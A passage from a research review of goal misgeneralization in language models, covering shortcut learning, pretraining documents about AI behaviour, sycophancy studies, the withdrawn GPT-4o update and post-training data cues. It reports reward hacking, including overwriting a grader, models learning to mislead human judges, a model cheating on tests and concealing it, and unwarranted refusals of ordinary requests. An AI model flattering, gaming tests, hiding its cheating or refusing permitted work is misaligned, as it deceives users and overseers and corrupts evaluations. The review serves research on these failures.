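$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-)$$

$L_0$ is the ordinary error on the examples. $L_+$ is the error when the model first reads a description of the intended rule, and $L_-$ is the error when it first reads a description of the misleading one. The minus sign rewards the model for doing badly after reading the misleading rule. The constants λ and γ set the strength of these two terms. After this training, the model followed the intended rule between 96.3 and 100 percent of the time without instruction at test time. Dropping either added term made the results much less reliable.

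The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. On the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 39.2 to 47.5 percent for Llama and from 45.1 to 50.3 percent for Qwen.

Another test asked for diagnoses from invented patient records, some of which included an early suggestion from someone else. The suggestion was right in 70 percent of the training records that had one. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama was right 65.8 percent of the time without a suggestion, but only 37.0 percent with a misleading one. The new objective raised accuracy with a misleading suggestion to 45.2 percent. Cases where the suggestion was wrong were common in the training data, yet the model still relied heavily on it, perhaps because it helped in training whenever the symptoms were hard to interpret.

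The method works only if developers can describe the misleading rule in advance. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) also requires knowing the misleading feature, but its method leaves the trained model unchanged. A second model rewrites each question with different values of that feature, and the method averages the first model's answers over the versions. The best variant came close to models fine-tuned on balanced data, but the right weights for the average depend on training data that may be unavailable. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to find the misleading feature without labels for it, which would ease the need to know it in advance.

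### False correlations in the pretraining text

Pretraining can also introduce proxies. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with a probability the researchers set, and otherwise the attribute was random. They pretrained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 descriptions of each of 10,000 people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about these people and to say "I don't know" about people absent from the pretraining data.

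As the link with the surname grew stronger, the models got worse at remembering people they had read about and more often invented facts about people they had not. Larger models did no better. Even when the surname determined an attribute 90 percent of the time, the models relied on it despite hundreds of separating cases in the text, people for whom the surname gave the wrong answer.

Guessing from a surname is reasonable when nothing else is known about a person, but it is wrong to present the guess as a fact. The researchers' theoretical analysis suggests that any model that generalises well will learn the links such guesses rely on.

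Wang and colleagues also found that false answers became harder to detect as the link grew stronger. Probes performed worse too, which weakens the hope that researchers could tell from a model's internals when it is relying on a proxy.

They looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, using factual questions. They couldn't measure false correlations directly there, so they counted how often the subject of the question and the subject of the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often the two appeared together, the more confident the models were and the more consistently they repeated the same answer. In the two smaller models, most methods for detecting false answers did little better than chance on the questions with the most overlap. Overlap on Wikipedia is a loose measure because it also reflects real connections, but the result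 suggests that scale and breadth have not removed the problem.

### Breaking ties and overturning biases

The language experiments fit an account from earlier work, in which a model relies more on a feature when the feature is easier to extract after pretraining and when the fine-tuning data provides more evidence for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) adopts this account and reports that reinforcement learning also favours features that are easier to extract. This matters because much post-training uses reinforcement learning.

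Pretraining therefore has the most influence when the fine-tuning data fits both the intended rule and its proxy. It can then lead the model to adopt either one. RoBERTa-base, for example, preferred grammar to the presence of the word "the", but preferred capital letters to grammar. When the data includes a few examples that distinguish the two rules, pretraining can increase the effect of each example.

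None of these experiments shows that pretraining alone stops a model from using a proxy that fine-tuning rewards. In the hair colour, HANS and diagnosis experiments, pretrained models still relied on a proxy that usually gave the right answer, and accuracy improved when the researchers changed the data or the objective. The labels in these experiments were correct or nearly so. Where raters are mistaken, adding more cases that separate the goal from the proxy would strengthen the proxy.

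### From toy rules to goals

Sorting sentences is very different from pursuing a goal, but goal misgeneralization is defined only by behaviour, so the same reasoning applies when two rules fit the training data equally well. Unlike in studies of deployed assistants, the researchers know both rules, control how often they disagree, and can count the examples needed to change which rule a model adopts.

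Thirty sentences can teach a model to prefer grammar, but that number probably doesn't carry over to teaching it to prefer what people want over what they approve of. Nobody has measured how easily a model can extract either what people want or what they approve of. Warstadt and colleagues expect higher-level features to need more data, so the number could be much larger. But a modern model may already have concepts for both, which could make it smaller.

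A rule about capital letters also affects nothing outside the task. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes research in which fine-tuning language models on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice or cheating to earn reward, made them behave badly well beyond that subject. What a model learns from ambiguous feedback in one task may therefore affect its behavior in others, which a test confined to the original task would miss.

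Adding separating examples worked in these experiments because the researchers knew the right label for each one. Developers can also get the right label in many cases where approval differs from intent, for example by showing raters an error they missed and asking them to judge again. They can't get it for work that nobody can check.

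## Experiments that change what the pretraining text says

Researchers can also change the text a model is trained on before fine-tuning and keep the later training the same. If the breadth of human text were enough to determine which goal a model pursues, small changes to that text should have little effect, because nearly all the cases that separate goals from proxies would remain. So if a small change greatly alters the model's behaviour, breadth alone can't determine the goal.

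Most of these experiments alter text about AI systems. A model acting as an AI assistant may draw on descriptions of how such systems behave in its pretraining text, and the web contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or pursue the wrong goal.

### Adding and removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* compares four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One read ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI or hostile machines, about 9 percent of the text, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The remaining two read the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries, about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. The systems behaved as their developers would want in one model's documents but not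 in the other's.

The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one, an AI system notices that it could easily game the metrics people use to judge its research. It can either exploit them or do useful work and tell the team that the metrics are flawed. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the action its developers would not want, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that vary the wording and the order of the options.

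The researchers took 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and for each one they generated about 2,800 documents of each type describing similar situations. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads beyond the added text. The table gives the scores in percent. The last column is for post-trained models prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

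| Text about AI | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before post-training | Articles, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned behaviour added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Aligned behaviour added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The documents about aligned behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The documents about misaligned behaviour raised the score slightly on the questions they matched but not on the others.

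The model trained on ordinary text scored 45 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. It also had the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position, which pushes the score towards 50 because every question appeared in both orders. Its score may therefore reflect the lack of a firm preference more than a preference for bad behaviour. Either way, training on hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text had not led it to clearly favour the intended action.

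The synthetic documents had a larger effect when they came late in training, even in smaller quantities. Some variants were trained on them only in the final billion tokens, half of which were synthetic. These variants received about a tenth as much synthetic text as the models trained on it throughout, yet their scores on the article questions moved further, to 74 percent when the documents showed misaligned behaviour and about 1 percent when they showed aligned behaviour. An ideal Bayesian learner would have given the smaller set of documents less weight, wherever it came in training.

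Training on fiction helped much less than training on the matched documents. For the fiction, the researchers rewrote public-domain books such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind AI companion. They suggest that stories are mostly plot and scenery, or that models of this size can't apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

### What post-training changed

All four models then went through the same post-training, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on documents about aligned behaviour kept its advantage. The model trained on the most text about misaligned behaviour scored 21 percent, better than the 34 percent of the model with unchanged text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The harm lasted in variants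 that were given documents about misaligned behaviour only late in training, and they scored 42 to 43 percent after post-training.

The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the system itself, so they did little to train against the behaviour under test. OLMo 2 7B, an openly available model of about the same size, scored 8 percent with the same prompt and without this intervention. Its training differed in many ways, but the comparison suggests that a model can reach a low score without the added documents.

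Further fine-tuning on about 700 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code barely changed the scores. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned, and the documents about aligned behaviour did not consistently protect against this.

### Documents about reward hacking

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025) tested a behaviour closer to the distinction between goals and proxies. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated one set of documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude always hacks rewards when it can, and another claiming that it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it.

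The researchers trained pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks meant to elicit cheating. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone, and a response counted as a hack if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. In the largest model, the rate of hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the documents claiming that Claude hacks, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the other set. In Haiku, a smaller model, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent after the first set and fell to 2.9 percent after the second. In each of two other models, one of the sets had no effect.

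Realistic post-training removed most of the serious effects. Attempts to overwrite the code that graded a programming task, already rare, fell to about zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except in one variant of the training, where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5 percent, compared with a baseline of 0.1 percent. Slight increases in reward hacking persisted, though some may have been due to chance.

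In another test, Hu and colleagues gave models supervised training in helpfulness, after which the models rarely reasoned about maximising reward. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All the models hacked more, but those trained on documents describing Claude as a reward hacker reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. So the documents' influence was hard to see after the supervised training, and became visible again when the feedback fitted both the goal and the proxy.

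### Breadth and emphasis

A model learns about proxies as well as the intended goal from web text, which was already a difficulty for Wentworth's argument. These experiments suggest that broader data widens the range of behaviour a model can adopt but does not determine which behaviour it adopts. In both experiments, changing what the text emphasised shifted the model's behaviour in one direction or the other, although nearly all of its other training text stayed the same.

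This inference has limits because the added documents were unlike ordinary web text, which does not include 2,800 articles about the same dilemma that all end the same way. Hu and colleagues used 92 million tokens of one set and 150 million of the other, all at the end of pretraining, and acknowledge that this makes the claims artificially prominent. A defender of web text could argue that its natural mixture favours the intended goal and that only an artificial concentration of documents overrides that tendency.

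The filtered model is the best evidence on the natural mixture of pretraining text, since it involved no synthetic documents. Removing text about AI lowered the misalignment score on the article questions by 14 points, but the keyword filter also removed much neutral writing about machine learning. The filtered model stayed close to chance on personality tests, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

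The scenario questions are also an indirect measure. They spell out both actions, and it is usually obvious which one the developers would prefer. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned system would. A low rate of misaligned choices therefore shows that a model predicts good conduct from an AI assistant in the situation described, but the model could behave differently on a real task. The questions also can't distinguish a model that pursues human approval from one that pursues what people actually intend, because an evaluator reading them can see everything that matters.

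### Two motives that fit the same examples

A more direct test trains models on different documents, then fine-tunes them on examples that fit either of two goals. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, and found that identical fine-tuning could lead to different values, depending on the specification.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to make this effect fail. In their invented world, a model decides which ship to send on a trading run. It can pick the cheapest crew, which maximises profit, or the crew required by a seven-rule charter. Because the setting is fictional, ordinary pretraining text should contain no hint about which motive is right. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about either dispatchers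 who follow the charter or dispatchers who pursue profit. They then gave both versions 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice.

On new cases where the motives conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose profit 92 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning, replacing 164 of the examples (2 percent) with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The first version's charter choices fell to 13 percent, and the second's profit choices fell to 46 percent. The profit motive may have been harder to change because finding the cheapest crew is simpler than applying seven rules.

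The pretraining text determined which of two motives the model learned while the feedback was ambiguous, but a few examples that distinguished the motives outweighed the text, much as they did in the grammar experiments. Here, such examples could just as easily lead the model away from the goal its developers intended. Where people provide the feedback, mistaken ratings could easily make up 2 percent of it.

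The first version still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often after the change, so a developer who only talked to it would not have noticed. Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates, by fine-tuning models on clear examples of five of the charter's rules and testing them on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53 percent of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, and 19 percent if it had not. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules in general terms instead of giving examples.

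### Pretraining beside post-training

AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about dangerous AI, responds in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* to readers who feared that publishing such scenarios would teach models to act them out. The group accepts that the effect exists but argues that it requires unusual conditions, with the documents far more prominent than they would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus and little later training against the behaviour. It cites the sharp fall in reward hacking after post-training in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and considers pretraining "a minority influence over the overall alignment of the model".

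*Alignment Pretraining* only partly answers this. It spread its documents through the whole corpus and their effect survived post-training, but they made up 1 percent of the corpus, a large share for one topic, and the post-training did not target the behaviour under test. The documents about misaligned behaviour did lasting harm only when they came late in training, where they are most prominent.

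If AI Futures Project is right, the optimistic argument about web text is weaker, because post-training that can override stories about treacherous machines can presumably also override what a model has learned from examples of good conduct.

A reader of the article suggested that pretraining could matter more than it seems to. Post-training may make a model flatter its users, but the model has also learned from pretraining what else flatterers tend to do, and that could affect its behaviour in situations post-training never covered. Another reader worried that a model might acquire bad goals in pretraining and then protect them by pretending to be aligned. Scott Alexander, replying for the project, expected models to learn to act as agents late in post-training and expected this to mostly replace any earlier goals, though he accepted that there could be complications.

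Geodesic Research, the Cambridge organisation that led the work on *Alignment Pretraining*, agrees that the later stages of training are the main danger. It argues in 2026 that long reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities may be the most important source of misalignment, because it can reward habits such as flattery or taking unauthorised actions to finish a task, and these habits may be hard to remove. The organisation therefore wants to give models a starting point that makes them less likely to form such habits, though it concedes that early interventions are not a complete solution. It says nobody has seriously tested how much a good starting point helps a model withstand this training, and it has begun such tests on large open models.

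In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents, then applied heavy reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. On the original scenario questions, the version trained on documents about aligned behaviour still did best and the one trained on documents about misaligned behaviour did worst, though the differences were smaller. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the two did about equally well, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set. In tests where the models acted as agents, average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that both sets may have helped by making alignment more salient to the model, however the AI systems in them behaved.

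Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the model's intended values) and stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved alignment on tests that looked nothing like this text. This conflicts with the weak results from fiction in the smaller models. Differences in model size, documents and later training could all explain the difference, but Geodesic notes that Anthropic did not describe the work in enough detail for others to replicate it.

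Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using a different model and cases where both motives earned the same reward. The charter documents had raised charter-following by 34 percent after supervised fine-tuning, but raised it by only 8 percent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, and the model then mostly chose profit. When the model could write out its reasoning first, it often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

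## What trained language models do when approval and intent part

Released language models are trained on far more human text than the models in most controlled experiments. Their behavior when a user's approval and actual intent call for different answers is therefore a direct test of whether broad pretraining is enough to separate intended goals from their proxies. The results are hard to interpret, though, because developers publish little about their post-training and outsiders can't rerun it with one thing changed.

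The most studied case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them even when this is inaccurate or bad for them. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may rate praise above criticism, even though they asked because they don't want to lose money. Web text contains many accounts of flatterers and their victims, some written long before *King Lear*, in which what people approve of differs from what they want. If the breadth of this text were enough to make models follow users' intent, they would rarely flatter.

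### Flattery before and after post-training

An early result suggested that models learn flattery from pretraining text. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models prompts in which, for example, a researcher called Alice says that her field is making remarkable progress and then asks whether most of its recent work is on the wrong track. Large models strongly favoured the answer that matched the speaker's opinion. The tendency grew with model size but hardly changed with the amount of training on human feedback, and it appeared even in models with no such training.

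The blogger nostalgebraist, in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), found this odd, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares the user's views. He ran one of the tests on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, and a commenter reported 56.7 percent for the base version of GPT-4. Only some of the models with further training clearly tended to agree with the user.

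One of the 2022 paper's authors suggested that the two analyses had used different statistics: the paper had counted how often the flattering answer was more likely, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. When nostalgebraist recalculated his results the paper's way, they barely changed. Matching the paper's prompt more closely also made little difference. Another commenter guessed that a base model will agree or argue depending on the kind of website the prompt resembles, in which case both results could be right.

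Later work found that counting changed answers mixes up two things. An answer changes only if a suggestion outweighs the model's confidence in its own answer, so a confident model can look independent while giving the suggestion just as much weight. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two separately in 13 versions of five open model families, from base models to finished assistants. Most of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability of each option. If a is the model's own answer and x the suggested one, the effect of the suggestion is

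$$\text{push}=\ln\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)}-\ln\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)}$$

where p₀ is the probability without the suggestion and pₛ the probability with it. The first term is the lead of the model's own answer. The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2. Its own answer then leads by ln 3, or about 1.1, in log-probability, and a push of 1.5 toward the suggested answer reverses that lead. If post-training changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.01, the lead becomes about 4.6 and the same push no longer reverses it. Post-training did increase the lead in every model family, by a factor of 2 to 20.

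Yao and colleagues found two kinds of behaviour with different origins. Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. They compared each base model with the finished models trained from it on ten pairs of suggestions, and both models ranked the pair in the same order in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the effect had nothing to do with trust, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. A professor's claim is often good evidence in web text, so a model that learned to predict such text would probably give it weight.

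The second behaviour appeared only after the model had answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers, but the finished models abandoned more than half of the answers they had been unsure of and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had been most confident in.

Naming a wrong alternative had a larger effect. "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52 percent of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, and 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply. OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed all of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. A bare objection carries little information about the right answer, so these changes look more like compliance than a response to evidence. The study used only the first letter of each answer, and models that reason at length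 before answering may behave differently.

### Which stage of post-training teaches it

Many researchers have blamed preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, because human raters often prefer agreement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three models whose developers released a copy after each stage. One test measured how often a model dropped a correct answer about maths or medicine under increasingly forceful rebuttals. Another reused the opinion questions of Perez and colleagues. The last scored advice for validating users, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. The figures are percentages, and higher means more flattering:

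| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreement with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
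| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, and by 4.2 points on average. Most of the flattery in advice appeared with supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a final stage of reinforcement learning after preference training.

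The high base scores on dropped answers seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, but Yang and colleagues used up to four rounds of argument, including citations, and had another model judge free-form replies. Base models often produce malformed text in that setting, and the researchers filtered out what they could. A single objection followed by a one-letter answer is a cleaner test, but it covers much less of what happens in conversation.

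Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers. Adding it made the models more flattering, though the effect was weak in OLMo 3. They then scored samples of training text along this direction. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from fine-tuning.

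This evidence doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Frontier models that had already had preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence. They also found that the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher on the flattery direction than the rejected ones in all three model families.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3's agreement with users more than doubled at the preference stage. Yang and colleagues, who measured agreement differently, found increases of only 2 to 4 points at that stage. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of models, with one model in each pair supplying the preferred answers and the other the rejected ones. The more the first model flattered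 compared with the second, the more the trained model flattered. A developer can therefore pass on flattery without selecting any answer for being flattering.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, components that move information between words, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model already had heads that carry a user's stated opinion and heads that retrieve the answer. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, and left the answer heads almost unchanged. The instruction-tuned model could still find the right answer, but the user's opinion had more influence on its response.

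### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift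 because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer when they read it. If the model encourages a rash decision, the person may give a thumbs-up and regret the decision a week later, but the rating doesn't change. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

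OpenAI's pre-release checks had the same weakness. The company gave the update to a small number of users and measured their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. These measures are close to the signal OpenAI had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on both. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company launched the update because users seemed to like it.

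OpenAI's written rules for its models explicitly discouraged flattery, and the model's training data included a great deal about flatterers, but neither outweighed a change in the reward. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that removes only the new reward signal.

### Accidental patterns in post-training data

In the GPT-4o case, the feedback favoured the wrong behaviour, but post-training can also go wrong when every example is correct. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that the way prompts happen to be phrased in each collection becomes a cue for that behaviour.

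One of their examples is Tülu 3, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI published all its post-training data. The data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is mistaken, partly to make it less sycophantic. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the right answer corrects the user. Those 250 examples fit the rules "correct false claims" and "deny any claim in this form" equally well. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the trained model wrongly replied that he did not invent it.

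To check the cause, the researchers retrained the model without such examples, or with added questions about real inventions and their correct answers. Both changes made the model deny true claims less often. The pretraining text must contain many true statements about inventors, but these did not stop the model from learning the cue.

Murray and colleagues built a search tool to find such faults without knowing the data. A researcher describes a fault, for example contradicting a user who is right. A language model then writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, such as "restricts the answer to yes or no". A judge model scores the target model's answers for the fault, and features from the worst cases are more likely to be used in the next round. A second tool starts from a bad answer, finds training answers that resemble it, and counts which features their prompts share.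 The researchers used this tool to trace Tülu 3's tendency to write unrequested code when a prompt used formal words to its training data. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses come from one coding collection.

The search found similar faults in commercial models:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.
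- Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked their son in a room as a riddle.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers.
- GPT-5.1 responded to a list of plans for different kinds of weather by writing a program.

Of the prompts the search tool kept for Haiku, 52 percent led the model to wrongly contradict a user, compared with 39 percent for Sonnet and 9 percent for Opus. The tool keeps the prompts that best trigger the faults, so these figures don't estimate how often the faults occur in ordinary use. But the faults recurred when the researchers reworded successful prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 answers to every version, with average failure rates usually in the tens of percent. The researchers couldn't trace the causes in the commercial models, whose training data is private.

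Murray and colleagues found no regular trend with model size in how consistently models followed such cues, although a larger model might be expected to rely less on them because it has learned more from pretraining. They measured three learned patterns, including a tendency to answer very briefly in Malay and Indonesian, in the versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them. Later stages of post-training strengthened some patterns and weakened others but generally did not remove them.

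The three versions started from the same family of base models, so this comparison tests how much a model can absorb and is weaker evidence about the effect of a much broader body of text. The result is consistent with the image experiments of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which pretraining gave almost no protection against a correlation in the fine-tuning data.

### Persuading the grader

Flattery is an easy way to win approval, but a more capable model can also make a wrong answer look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used a standard method based on human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers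 that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Rewarding answers that look correct is enough to favour ones that exploit what a hurried reader will miss, which is also what an evaluator simulator would do. A probe that could detect deception planted in other models did not work on these models. Judges with more time would presumably have caught more of the errors, so the study shows what happens under only one level of scrutiny.

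Developers can replace human judges with automatic tests, which don't get tired and can't be swayed by a persuasive answer. But passing the tests is also a proxy for writing a correct program. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 hard programming tasks. Without the tests in the prompt, the models solved between 15.5 and 24.4 percent at the first attempt. With all the tests visible, they solved between 37.2 and 54.7 percent, a range that includes runs in which the prompt forbade them to use the tests. The improvement isn't necessarily cheating, since tests also show what a program should do, and a person who had read them would find them hard to ignore. But forbidding the models to use the tests didn't cancel the tests' influence.

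In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup (METR, 2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the test environment and then tried to hide what it had done.

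METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting those attempts as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed much of the data on the longest tasks, according to R&D World. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest because, on many of the hard tasks, the model passed the check without doing the work.

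### A proxy, a bad reward or a mistake

These cases don't all have the same cause. OpenAI's update and the models that misled hurried readers look like specification gaming, because the reward was flawed. Tülu 3's denial of Franklin's invention fits goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the training answers were correct. Retraining with counterexamples also reduced the problem, as it did in CoinRun.

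Some failures are plain errors. A model may agree with a wrong claim because it hasn't learned the answer, and Yao and colleagues found that models gave up low-confidence answers far more readily than high-confidence ones. Missing knowledge doesn't explain why a model drops its most confident answers, or why Haiku denied the sum and gave the correct result in the same reply.

GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify. If the automatic tests in its training sometimes accepted solutions that exploited flaws, the reward was flawed. If they accepted only honest solutions, the model had generalised "pass the check" from cases where passing meant doing the work. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to tell. Ordinary mistakes would not explain attempts at concealment, although The Decoder's description is second-hand and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before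 publication.

The reported attempts, like the concealment by Anthropic's Mythos, suggest that the model could tell what its evaluators would accept. Few experiments go further and ask a model to describe the user's intent immediately before it acts against that intent.

Murray and colleagues provide indirect evidence. The faults became much rarer when they tested Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts, which describe the intended behaviour at length. The models may have known what users wanted and needed only a reminder. But a further experiment with Tülu 3 suggests that the improvement may have come from the added text itself, whatever its content. The model denied true claims less often when other exchanges came before the questions about inventions, even if those exchanges had nothing to do with inventions or were themselves examples of denial. Any extra text made the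 prompt look less like the short questions in the training data, which may have been enough to weaken the cue.

### When models follow the intent

Models often follow a user's intent rather than the wording of a request. A model that took the question "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" literally would give a date. Every version of Tülu 3 that researchers trained in their experiments on invention questions rejected such false claims more than 90 percent of the time. The models thus learned the intended behaviour for false claims and the proxy for true ones from the same small set of examples.

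Refusals vary just as widely between models from one developer. All of the prompts that the search for unwarranted refusals kept for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 led to an unwarranted refusal, but only 1 percent of those it kept for Opus 4.5 did. So training on web text and then fine-tuning doesn't inevitably produce this fault, though Anthropic hasn't said what it did differently with Opus 4.5.

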